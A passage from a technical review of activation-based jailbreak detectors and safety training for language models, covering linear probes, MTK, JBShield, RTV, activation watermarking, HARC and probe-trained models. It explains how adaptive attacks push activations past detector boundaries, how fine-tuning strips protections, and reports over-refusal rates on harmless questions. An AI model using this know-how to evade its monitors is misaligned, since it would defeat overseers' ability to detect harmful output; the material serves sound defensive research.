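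The third measurement repeats Zhao and colleagues' steering test after 0, 16 and 256 examples to see whether adding the harmfulness direction still makes the model judge a request harmful. A stable effect would suggest that the direction's meaning is fixed, but if the effect reversed, a higher score would no longer indicate greater harm.

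## Inputs optimized against the detector itself

The attacks in earlier sections were designed to make the model comply, and they got past detectors mostly as a side effect, when a probe's score happened to fall. An adaptive attacker deliberately searches for an input that lowers the detector's score and still produces the harmful answer. The difficulty depends on how far the score has to fall and whether the model can give harmful answers when the score is low.

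### The distance to the boundary

A linear probe flags a prompt if its score, s = w·h + b, is above zero. An activation's distance from the boundary, where s = 0, is

distance = |s| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the earlier two-number example, the probe has w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3.9. Harmful prompt C, at (5, 3), scores 5.8 − 3.9 = 1.9. Since w has length 1, C is 1.9 units from the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten would raise the score to 19 and make the probe almost certain that C is harmful, but the distance would still be 1.9. High confidence therefore doesn't mean that a prompt is far from the boundary.

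The shortest path to the boundary runs directly opposite to w and takes C to (3.48, 1.86). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so small changes can add up. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers and every weight is 1/64, which again gives w a length of 1. Moving the same distance of 1.9 then requires changing each number by only about 0.03.

An attacker can't make that change directly, because the attacker chooses the tokens and the model computes the activations from them. Many points in activation space may not correspond to any prompt, and changing the tokens also moves the activation in other directions, which can spoil the answer. Evasion therefore requires a prompt that scores below the threshold and still gets the harmful answer. We can't tell from the distance formula whether such a prompt exists.

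Lowering the score of a detector based on the refusal direction helps an attacker both evade the detector and get the model to comply. Arditi and colleagues found that models largely stopped refusing when this direction was removed from their activations. A harmfulness direction might be safer if the model needed the harmfulness signal to write a harmful answer. But in *HARC*, automated rewriting and code disguises lowered that signal too, although neither was aimed at a detector.

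By 2024, researchers had shown that probes which caught most ordinary jailbreaks could lose nearly all their recall to inputs optimized against them.

### Five detectors under adaptive attack

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors under this kind of attack in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They criticize most earlier detectors for assuming a boundary of the form w·h + b, which stops separating the classes once an attacker optimizes against the same features. They also developed MTK, which Tehabsim and colleagues later tested.

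They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then attacked each one with suffixes designed to defeat it. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught.

| Detector | What it measures | Ordinary suffixes | Adaptive, Llama-2-7B | Adaptive, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | similarity to a refusal direction | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | several linear boundaries at one layer | 73% | 0% | 0% |
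| HSF | small classifier on final-layer activations | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | gradients instead of activations | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | nearest reference prompts at every layer | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The paper's table caption and text disagree about which attack prompts were used for the ordinary-suffix column. The caption describes them as ordinary suffix attacks. The text implies they were the same prompts as in the adaptive test, but the two sets of results are too different for that to be true.

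SaP's result shows that adding more linear boundaries isn't enough to stop adaptive attacks. SaP accepts a prompt only if its activation is on the safe side of every boundary, yet it caught none of these attacks. The region inside the boundaries was still large enough to include prompts that produced harmful answers.

At each layer, MTK sorts 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt, then records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. It flags the new prompt if the sequence of ranks across layers is unusual for a harmless prompt. An attacker therefore has to make the prompt look normal at every layer, not just one.

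Zhang and colleagues estimated how often an attack both succeeds and escapes detection:

undetected success = attack success × (1 − recall)

For HiddenDetect on Llama-2, an estimated 78% of attacks (0.81 × 0.96) both succeed and evade detection. For MTK, the estimates are 17% on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna. These estimates assume that success and detection are independent, but Luo and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks tend to receive lower harmfulness scores from internal detectors. The true figures for MTK could be as high as 24% and 15%, the shares of attacks it missed, but these would still be far below the rates for the other four detectors.

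A more serious doubt is whether the attack on MTK was strong enough. Ranks change in jumps, so an automated search can't easily tell whether a small change to a prompt is helping, and the researchers had to use a smooth substitute for MTK's score. A poorly guided search can fail even if prompts that would evade the detector exist. The researchers also chose the version of each attack that produced the most harmful answers, which may not be the one that produced the most *undetected* harmful answers.

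### JBShield's two directions

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tried to make a linear detector more selective by using two directions, based on the idea that a jailbreak contains both harmful content and something that makes the model comply with it.

To find the toxic direction, they paired harmful prompts with benign ones, subtracted the activations in each pair, and took the main direction of the differences. They found the jailbreak direction in the same way from pairs of jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. For a new prompt with activation h, the two scores are

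toxic score = cos(h − mean benign, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(h − mean harmful, jailbreak direction)

Here cos is cosine similarity. Each score uses the layer where the two groups' average similarity was lowest, and JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

The rule is meant to leave alone plain harmful requests, which the model can normally refuse without help, and harmless role play, which doesn't need to be blocked. The harmful requests should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, and the role play should have the reverse.

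JBShield averaged 95% accuracy across nine kinds of jailbreak and five models. It needed only 30 prompts of each type for calibration, but these included examples of the attack it was then tested on. In a control that many later studies lack, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 role-play jailbreaks with a harmless one. JBShield correctly classified more than 90% of these prompts as harmless on Llama-2, Llama-3 and the smaller Vicuna model, but only 19% on Mistral and the larger Vicuna. On those two models, the toxic direction was probably responding to the role play itself.

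Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker evade detection by pushing either score below its threshold. If the toxic score catches 90% of attacks and the jailbreak score catches 95%, the combined rule can catch at most 90%.

JBShield's developers reported 0% attack success on Llama-3-8B in their own adaptive test, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reported an average of 46.2% with stronger adaptive attacks. That average excludes requests for which the search produced no finished prompt, and including them would lower it to about 43%.

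JBShield's second component changes the model's activations to make refusal more likely. With that component active, attack success was 24% to 31%. The original paper is unclear about whether its 0% applies to the detector alone or to the second component, so either figure could be the fairer comparison. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each type still left attack success against it at 44% to 64%.

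### A replacement based on 15 similarities

Derya and Sunar designed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes a prompt's activations at the last five tokens in three layers of Llama-3-8B and computes the cosine similarity between each activation and that layer's refusal direction. The resulting 15 numbers are the prompt's fingerprint.

RTV then measures how unusual the fingerprint is. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful calibration prompts, it computes an average fingerprint for each class and a covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a fingerprint f from a class with average μ and covariance matrix Σ is

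d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This distance is measured relative to the normal variation within the class. If the 15 numbers varied independently, computing it would mean dividing each number's deviation from the average by its standard deviation, then combining the results as in an ordinary distance. The covariance matrix also accounts for numbers that normally rise and fall together.

As an invented example, suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers, one from each of two layers. Among harmless prompts, each number averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their correlation is 0.9.

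| Prompt | Fingerprint | Ordinary distance from average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| B | (0.25, 0.15) | 0.07 | 4.5 |

Both prompts are the same Euclidean distance from the average, and neither has an unusual value at either layer. Prompt B stands out because its value is high at one layer and low at the other, which rarely happens when the values at the two layers have a correlation of 0.9.

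RTV scores a prompt by its distance to the harmless class or the harmful class, whichever is closer. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold that 5% of the calibration prompts exceed. RTV therefore detects prompts that resemble neither class. A plain harmful request usually passes because it resembles other harmful requests, and RTV relies on the model to refuse it.

A linear probe accepts everything on one side of its boundary, so an attacker who pushes the score far lower than necessary still evades it. RTV also flags inputs that overshoot, because it accepts only a limited region around each class.

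On the attacks that defeated JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all 164 of them at a nominal 5% false positive rate and 81% at 1%. These attacks were adapted to JBShield but not to RTV, which Derya and Sunar designed after studying them.

RTV caught at least 96% of the prompts in each of six other kinds of jailbreak, but only 88% of ordinary suffixes, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of requests reworded by PAIR. JBShield caught 98%, 97% and 77% of these three, although it had been given examples of each attack. RTV caught every prompt in Zulu and Base64, but its harmless test prompts were all everyday instructions from Alpaca. It may therefore be detecting unusual prompts rather than harmful ones, in which case it might flag harmless Zulu just as often.

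Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, including its calibration data and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. It took 13 times as many search steps per request as the attack on JBShield, and many runs reached the limit without succeeding. Including the steps spent on failed runs, it needed roughly 90 to 100 times as many steps per success as the attack on JBShield. With only 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 14%.

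### Does suppressing refusal conflict with looking normal?

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV is hard to evade because the attacker has to push activations away from the refusal direction to get an answer, yet keep the prompt positively aligned with that direction to look harmless.

Models don't normally refuse harmless prompts, which is a problem for this argument. The paper's refusal direction is the mean for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones, so harmless prompts should score lower along it. Suppressing refusal would therefore move a harmful prompt towards the harmless average, at least until it passed that average.

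The paper reports positive similarities for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts. This is the opposite of what its own definition implies, so the sign of the direction is probably reversed somewhere. Assuming a reversed sign doesn't fix the argument, because suppressing refusal would then raise the similarity, and a higher similarity also makes a prompt look harmless.

An attacker may still be unable to make all 15 numbers consistent, even if they can make any one of them look normal, and Mahalanobis distance measures that inconsistency. The attacks on JBShield had similarities near zero at layer 18, where most of the optimization took place in the strongest test, but by layer 32 the similarities had drifted towards those of harmful prompts. Controlling one layer evidently gave little control over later ones. Difficulty keeping the numbers consistent is a more plausible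 explanation than a direct conflict between the goals, but the experiments don't isolate it.

According to the text, part of the adaptive attack was supposed to move the fingerprint towards the harmless class, but the printed formula rewards distance from that class. The 7% figure may stand if this is only a misprint. If the experiment used the formula as printed, that part of the attack worked against its purpose, and the low success rate is weak evidence that RTV resists adaptive attacks.

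Derya and Sunar also point out that every prompt that evaded RTV got a harmful answer, and take this as evidence that evasion is the hard part. But about 95% of all the attack prompts overcame the model's refusal, and only 11 of 200 also evaded detection. Even if evasion and refusal were unrelated, there would be a better than even chance that the model would refuse none of those 11.

### Hiding the direction behind a secret key

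RTV and MTK make the attacker's target harder to reach, while activation watermarking hides it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) addresses a weakness of ordinary probes. Anyone with a similar model and some labelled data can train their own probe, which will probably find nearly the same direction as the provider's. An attacker can then test attacks on this copy without the provider seeing them.

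A watermark replaces the direction the model learned naturally with a random vector w, which the provider generates from a secret key. The provider then fine-tunes the model on harmful and harmless replies. Training pulls activations towards w for harmful replies and towards −w for harmless ones. It also penalizes changes in the model's next-word predictions, so that the model otherwise behaves much as before.

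The detector scores the model's reply rather than the prompt. It computes the cosine similarity between w and the activation at each token of the reply, then takes an average that gives later tokens more weight, because replies tend to become more explicitly harmful as they go on. For example, if a four-token reply has similarities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the plain average is 0.20, but the weighted average is 0.27 with weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

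The attacker may know everything about this method except the key. Guessing a key helps little, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the study, has 3,584 numbers per activation, so the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.017. Moving an activation ten units along a guessed direction would typically change its component along the key by less than 0.2.

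Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with two text-based guard models and an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. They used AutoDAN, first without targeting the monitor and then in an adaptive version optimized against a substitute for it. The watermark's substitute had a different key. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

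| Monitor | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Practising on a copy made the attack more effective against the ordinary probe, as expected, but less effective against the watermark, which missed 37% of the harmful replies. That isn't the watermark's worst case, because an attacker who knows about the monitor can still use the non-adaptive attack. A fairer comparison uses each monitor's worse result. By that measure, the watermark still does better, missing 68% of the harmful replies compared with 93% for the ordinary probe.

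The watermark's AUROC on the non-adaptive AutoDAN attack was 0.90, another case of a good AUROC despite poor recall at a low false positive rate. On the other three non-adaptive attacks, the watermark missed 34% to 67% of harmful replies. It did better than the ordinary probe on two of them but worse on the third, where it missed 46% and the probe missed 33%.

The key does seem to help. Across pairs of keys, 24% to 59% of the prompts that evaded one detector also evaded the other. Practising against four keys at once didn't help the attacker much. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts evaded all four detectors, and 6 of those 16 also evaded a fifth. Aremu and colleagues suggest that the prompts that transfer produce replies with a weak watermark under any key. If so, hiding the direction can't stop those prompts, because fine-tuning never connected their replies to the signal.

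The comparison with the ordinary probe doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, though, because the watermark also involves fine-tuning the model, which could make harmful replies easier to detect even if everyone knew the direction. Another test also leaves the cause unclear. AutoDAN attacks built against a watermarked Mistral model got harmful replies from the unmodified Qwen model 31.7% of the time, but got harmful and undetected replies from the watermarked Qwen model only 0.5% of the time. If the watermarked Qwen model had complied as often as the unmodified one and the detector had missed 37% of its harmful replies, the second figure would have been about 12%. The fine-tuning may have made the model comply less often, or the detector may have worked better on these prompts.

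Fine-tuning modestly lowered scores, by 2.2 percentage points on a coding benchmark and 1.7 on a set of school maths problems. It hardly changed results on two general reasoning and knowledge tests.

The method also depends on the attacker getting no feedback from the detector. Aremu and colleagues intend it for silent monitoring, where the provider reviews flagged conversations later. If the provider blocked flagged replies instead, each block would show the attacker that the detector had flagged that reply. An attacker with leaked weights from the fine-tuned model could probably recover the direction by training a probe on its activations. The study didn't test blocking or leaked weights.

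### A response-time probe with withdrawn results

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, also moved detection to the reply, using a linear probe on the first few generated tokens. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's empirical results are not supported, so they are not evidence for or against response-time probes. Mitra had reported that on Llama-3.1-8B the probe caught 65% of attacks designed to evade it, while 30% still succeeded, and that on Mistral-7B it caught none of the adaptive variants.

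The notice doesn't change the paper's theoretical argument that any defence which checks whether an activation looks benign at a single layer will miss attacks whose activations look benign there. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that an attacker can find such a prompt and still get a harmful answer. An adaptive test is needed to determine that.

### Models, attackers and evaluators

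All of the usable adaptive results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. Wu and Wei found that harmfulness in wrapped requests becomes easier to detect as models grow, but they used static attacks. A larger model might represent harm more clearly and so be harder to fool. But it might also be able to give harmful answers to a wider range of disguised prompts, so an attacker would have more prompts to choose from.

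The range of attackers tested is also narrow. MTK and RTV were tested against adaptive suffix searches, and the watermark against an adaptive version of AutoDAN. None was tested against people who could change strategy after each failure. Variety matters because, in its own static tests, RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, which were not designed to evade it. The test didn't measure how many of those prompts would have produced harmful answers.

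The suffix tests also left out probes that score an input by their highest running average over its tokens. A suffix can't pull that score below the level it reached in the request. The activation-based detectors in these tests read only the last token or the last few, where a suffix has the most influence.

The teams that designed MTK, RTV and the watermark also ran the adaptive tests of them, and a team may not think of the attack that breaks its own defence. The reported success rate of attacks against JBShield on Llama-3-8B was zero until another team attacked it. In Tehabsim and colleagues' static test, MTK detected 0.2% of inputs from one suffix attack on Llama-3, whereas its developers reported 76% for adaptive suffix attacks on Llama-2. The two tests used different models and reference prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the developers' figure isn't a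 reliable guide to how MTK performs in other settings.

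## Training models so that the signal survives attack

Most of the detectors described so far read activations from models with ordinary safety training, which rewards refusals but doesn't control how many directions produce them. The refusal direction could therefore be fragile because of how the models were trained, not because it is linear. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove one of them.

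Three other methods from 2026 change the training more directly. One makes the model refuse through several directions, one ties the harmfulness signal to the refusal signal, and one penalizes replies that a probe scores as harmful. All three made jailbreaks much less successful. These results don't show whether a detector would work better on the retrained models, because jailbreaks can also fail because a model refuses more or gives useless answers.

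### Refusing through several directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes ordinary safety training as "fail-open" because the model complies when a single component fails. After Coalson and Hong removed one direction from four chat models, the models complied with 60% to 92% of harmful requests.

More refusal training doesn't always fix this. Coalson and Hong gave Gemma-2-9B extra training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Requests with reversed word order still succeeded 82% of the time and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring activation along that direction during the reply cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The attack evidently worked because it suppressed that one signal.

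Their own method repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction and all the earlier ones from the activations, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway.

The removal in step 2 is

x′ = x − QQᵀx

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that together span every direction found so far. Suppose an activation is (5, 3, 2) and the first two directions lie along the first two axes. Removal leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model can only learn to refuse by using the third number. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones, with nothing removed.

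The table shows average attack success over six kinds of jailbreak, along with refusals of 50 harmless XSTest questions.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Harmless questions refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 4% |

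Part of the gain on the Llama-2 and Gemma models may come from refusing more. This is partly obscured in the paper's headline compliance rate of 88.5% on harmless prompts, which averages XSTest with everyday Alpaca instructions that the models almost always answer. Training also included 200 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, so the 50 test questions were similar to ones the models had trained on. But more refusal can't explain the whole gain. Latent adversarial training, an older method that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, had a similar average attack success rate (2.1%, against 1.6% for the new method) but refused 39% of the XSTest questions, compared with 20% for the new method. General ability fell only slightly, with average accuracy on six benchmarks dropping from 63.4% to 62.9%.

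The attacks were partly adaptive. Coalson and Hong reran the searches for suffixes, AutoDAN prompts and PAIR rewrites against each retrained model, but they optimized only for getting an answer, not for lowering all the refusal directions at once. The method also gave Llama-3-8B little protection against prefilled answers, where the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. These attacks still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time.

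### Do the extra directions explain the refusals?

To test whether each direction works alone, Coalson and Hong added the ten directions one at a time to Llama-3-8B's activations on harmless prompts. Five reduced compliance below 80%, and three reduced it below 10%. The rule for accepting a new direction weakens this test, because it requires only a tiny difference from the earlier ones. A later direction could overlap heavily with the first and cause refusal partly through that overlap.

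Removing the directions gives stronger evidence of redundancy. With all ten removed, attack success on plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, step 2 had removed only the newest direction each time, so the model could keep relying on the others. Removing all ten of its directions raised attack success to 97%.

Jailbreaks still weakened the signal. Directions 1 to 5 were active on harmful prompts, and the attacks lowered their activation by 10% to 58%:

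| Attack | Directions 1 and 2 | Directions 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | down 10–15% | down 10–15% |
| AutoDAN and PAIR | down 53–58% | down 25–45% |

For a detector, the remaining gap between harmful and harmless prompts matters more than the percentage drop. Plain harmful prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with these directions, and harmless prompts had at most 0.03. A 58% drop takes 0.08 to about 0.03, so a detector using direction 1 or 2 could lose most of its ability to detect these attacks. Similarity with directions 3 to 5 would stay at roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so a detector using those might do better, but Coalson and Hong didn't test one or measure harmless prompts in the same wrappers.

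Coalson and Hong attribute the model's resistance to the directions that stay active. But the model also refused with all ten directions removed, so something else can produce refusals too. Directions 6 to 10 were barely active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training may have created nonlinear mechanisms. A new direction, optimized after training, did more damage than removing the original ten, raising attack success on Llama-3-8B to 17%. The training clearly made refusal more robust, but a linear probe may not be able to detect some of what makes it robust.

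### Coupling harmfulness with refusal

*HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) is designed to make two signals rise and fall together. This is nearly the opposite of the approach taken by Coalson and Hong, who want signals that can fail separately.

The training is meant to close the gap between the harmfulness and refusal directions, which is widest in Llama-3.1-8B's late layers, where the two are nearly perpendicular. Suppose harmfulness is the first number in an activation and refusal is the second. A jailbreak that moves a harmful prompt from (4, 4) to (4, 0) leaves the harmfulness score at 4 but cuts the refusal score to zero, so the model can represent the harm and still comply. If the refusal direction were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the same activation would still score 3.2 for refusal, and the attacker would have to reduce the harmfulness signal as well.

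The depth of the gap depends on the model. The directions come together at a middle layer in Llama but not in Qwen2.5-7B, where their cosine similarity stays between about 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. The method therefore uses a formula to pick its layers, which chose layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen.

For each harmful training prompt, the loss is

loss = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

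Here p_harm is the cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and p_ref is the similarity with the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. A prompt with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = −0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, most of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive similarity with either direction.

The same rule applies to the start of the reply, with the separate reply directions mentioned earlier. Those directions came from comparing refusals, harmless answers, and harmful answers, which the researchers obtained by removing the refusal direction. Because the model also reads the reply, it can still react when an attack has hidden the harm in the prompt. The full training also includes ordinary refusal examples and a penalty for changing harmless answers.

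The table shows the main results. The paper calls the attack figures success rates, but its appendix defines them as a judge's average harmfulness rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
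| Request disguised as code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

Here the models became safer while refusing fewer harmless questions, and their general ability hardly changed. Without the two coupling terms, training used only the refusal examples and the penalty for changing harmless answers, and the average rating over three of the attacks was 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen. Adding the coupling terms lowered these to 0.120 and 0.173 and also reduced refusals of harmless questions. Coupling at the prompt alone gave 0.120 and 0.147, so the reply terms weren't needed for the average improvement in robustness.

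The results for larger models are more mixed. Llama-3.1-70B's average rating over the four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 0.523 to 0.148. However, the Qwen model refused 14.8% of a second set of harmless prompts, up from 2.7%.

Training also changed the activations. Persona role play and automated rewriting had each suppressed one of Llama's two signals, but after training, both kinds of prompt were close to plain harmful requests on both signals. This is better evidence that the representation changed than a fall in attack success alone. But the comparison didn't include harmless requests in the same role-play or rewritten form, so the model may be reacting partly to the form.

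Requests disguised as code stayed among the harmless prompts. The paper's explanation is that coupling has little effect where there is no signal to amplify, because the gradient grows with the activation's component along each direction. That isn't how cosine similarity behaves. The size of its gradient is

√(1 − p²) / |h|

which is largest when p is zero, that is, when the activation h is perpendicular to the direction. A simpler explanation is that the training data didn't include these attacks, so the loss never acted on them directly.

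The paper tests only static attacks and leaves adaptive ones to future work. Coupling could even make detection harder against an adaptive attacker, because it makes the two directions more alike. Reading both then gives less independent information, and an attack that lowers the reading along one is more likely to lower the other.

### Training against a probe

The third method uses a probe as the source of the safety training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts with two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral-7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama-3-8B without its refusal direction. At each step, the model writes replies, a probe scores every token at layer 19, and training lowers the scores:

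loss = average of max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score for a token and a positive z means harmful. The loss reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. Another term limits changes to the model's answers on ordinary instructions.

The experiment compared a frozen probe with one that was trained further after every update to the model. Each round of probe training used the same 1,500 labelled replies, with activations from the updated model.

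With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but the replies stayed harmful. The model had shifted its activations for harmful and harmless replies together until both were on the harmless side of the fixed boundary, much as the role-play wrapper did in the earlier example. An updated probe can move its boundary to follow such a shift. The updated probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training.

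The next table shows how harmful the replies to 40 requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The nonlinear detector combines 16 boundaries.

| Model and training | Plain request | Optimized suffix | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no probe training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, updated nonlinear detector | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
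| Llama without refusal, no probe training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama without refusal, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama without refusal, updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama without refusal, updated nonlinear detector | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Original Llama-3-8B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The suffix results are hard to interpret because suffixes made the two untrained models less harmful than plain requests did. This is probably because those models already complied with plain requests, and the added text made their answers worse. Prefilled answers are a better test, and on that test the updated probes clearly beat the original Llama's ordinary safety training. The researchers ran the suffix search against each trained model but didn't aim it at the probe, so they say the results can't establish security.

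These models don't refuse more often, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests. Asked for a bomb tutorial, one retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many were broken or repetitive text, particularly from Mistral. The models refused at most 6% of harmless XSTest questions, but a refusal rate may miss broken answers to harmless questions, which are the more relevant problem for these models. Benchmark scores are somewhat reassuring, although Llama's instruction-following score fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Qwen3-14B's replies stayed coherent when the researchers used the same method to train it for honesty.

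### Can a new probe still read the harm?

Training against a probe could in principle teach a model to hide the property the probe measures. To check for this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the retrained models and tested these probes on held-out labelled replies.

| Training | Mistral AUROC | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
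| Updated nonlinear detector | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Training with a frozen probe barely improved behaviour, yet harmfulness stayed about as readable as before. A readable signal is therefore not evidence that the model is safe. The original detector may also no longer work, because the direction had turned so far. A developer who trains a model this way would have to refit any probe used to monitor it.

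The test used existing harmful and harmless replies, not jailbreaks, so it shows that the signal survived the training but not whether it would survive an attack. It's also unclear how much the new probes depend on wording. On another harmless "bomb" recipe, a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest. The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but it could equally be a false alarm like those Wang and colleagues produced with harmless questions about bread.

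The three studies show that training can make harmful answers much harder to obtain, and *HARC* shows that training can also move some attacks back towards the harmful side of a direction. But none of them measured what share of jailbreaks a probe would catch in the retrained model at a fixed false positive rate, so they don't yet show that a linear detector becomes reliable under attack.

### How easily further training undoes the protection

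An attacker with access to a model's weights can also retrain it. On Llama-3.1-8B, about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo *HARC*'s protection, roughly the same number as for ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, an older method that redirects harmful activations more broadly, took about 400 to undo.

The models trained against probes were even more fragile. The Llama trained against the updated nonlinear detector had a harmfulness score of 0.09, which rose to 0.83 after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, while the original Llama-3-8B's score stayed at about 0.12. A developer could therefore remove the protection by accident while adapting the model to a new task.

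## Probes in deployed systems under red-teaming

In January 2026, two companies described probes built for their own commercial models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues tested probes meant to detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

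Anthropic and Google tested different things and defined failure differently, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results. People Anthropic paid to try to break its system found no method that worked on every target question, while Google's probes missed a large share of disguised attacks.

### A linear probe that reads every layer

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used two separate language models as classifiers, one reading the prompt and the other reading only the reply. Attackers got past them by scattering a harmful request through harmless text and having the model disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

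Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Requests split into scattered pieces often became detectable once the model began to reassemble them. Similarly, the meaning of a request written in cipher may become clear only as the model decodes it.

They then trained a linear probe to do a similar job more cheaply. For each token t, it adds up weighted activations from all L layers of the model:

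z_t = w₁·h₁,t + w₂·h₂,t + … + w_L·h_L,t + b

A linear probe that reads all the layers together still uses a single direction, but in their combined space. Hiding the signal at one layer may not be enough to evade the probe, although a very low score at some layers can cancel a high score at others. In tests, probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

During training, the researchers averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. If one token scores 20 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is about −0.6, which is lower than if all 16 tokens had scored 3. In use, the system blends each new score into a running average, which has a similar effect and requires storing only one number.

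The training labels created another problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those as harmful too. The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each position by

weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

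where z̄_t is the smoothed score. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, the last gets about 95% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the earlier positions can then keep their low scores at little cost. In a harmless one, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the reply.

Anthropic trained its probe for the way it would be used, which may matter a great deal. Google's running-average probe, which flagged most harmless security conversations, was trained on averages over whole prompts but used the highest running average to score conversations.

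### Static tests of the probe

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract weapons information. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

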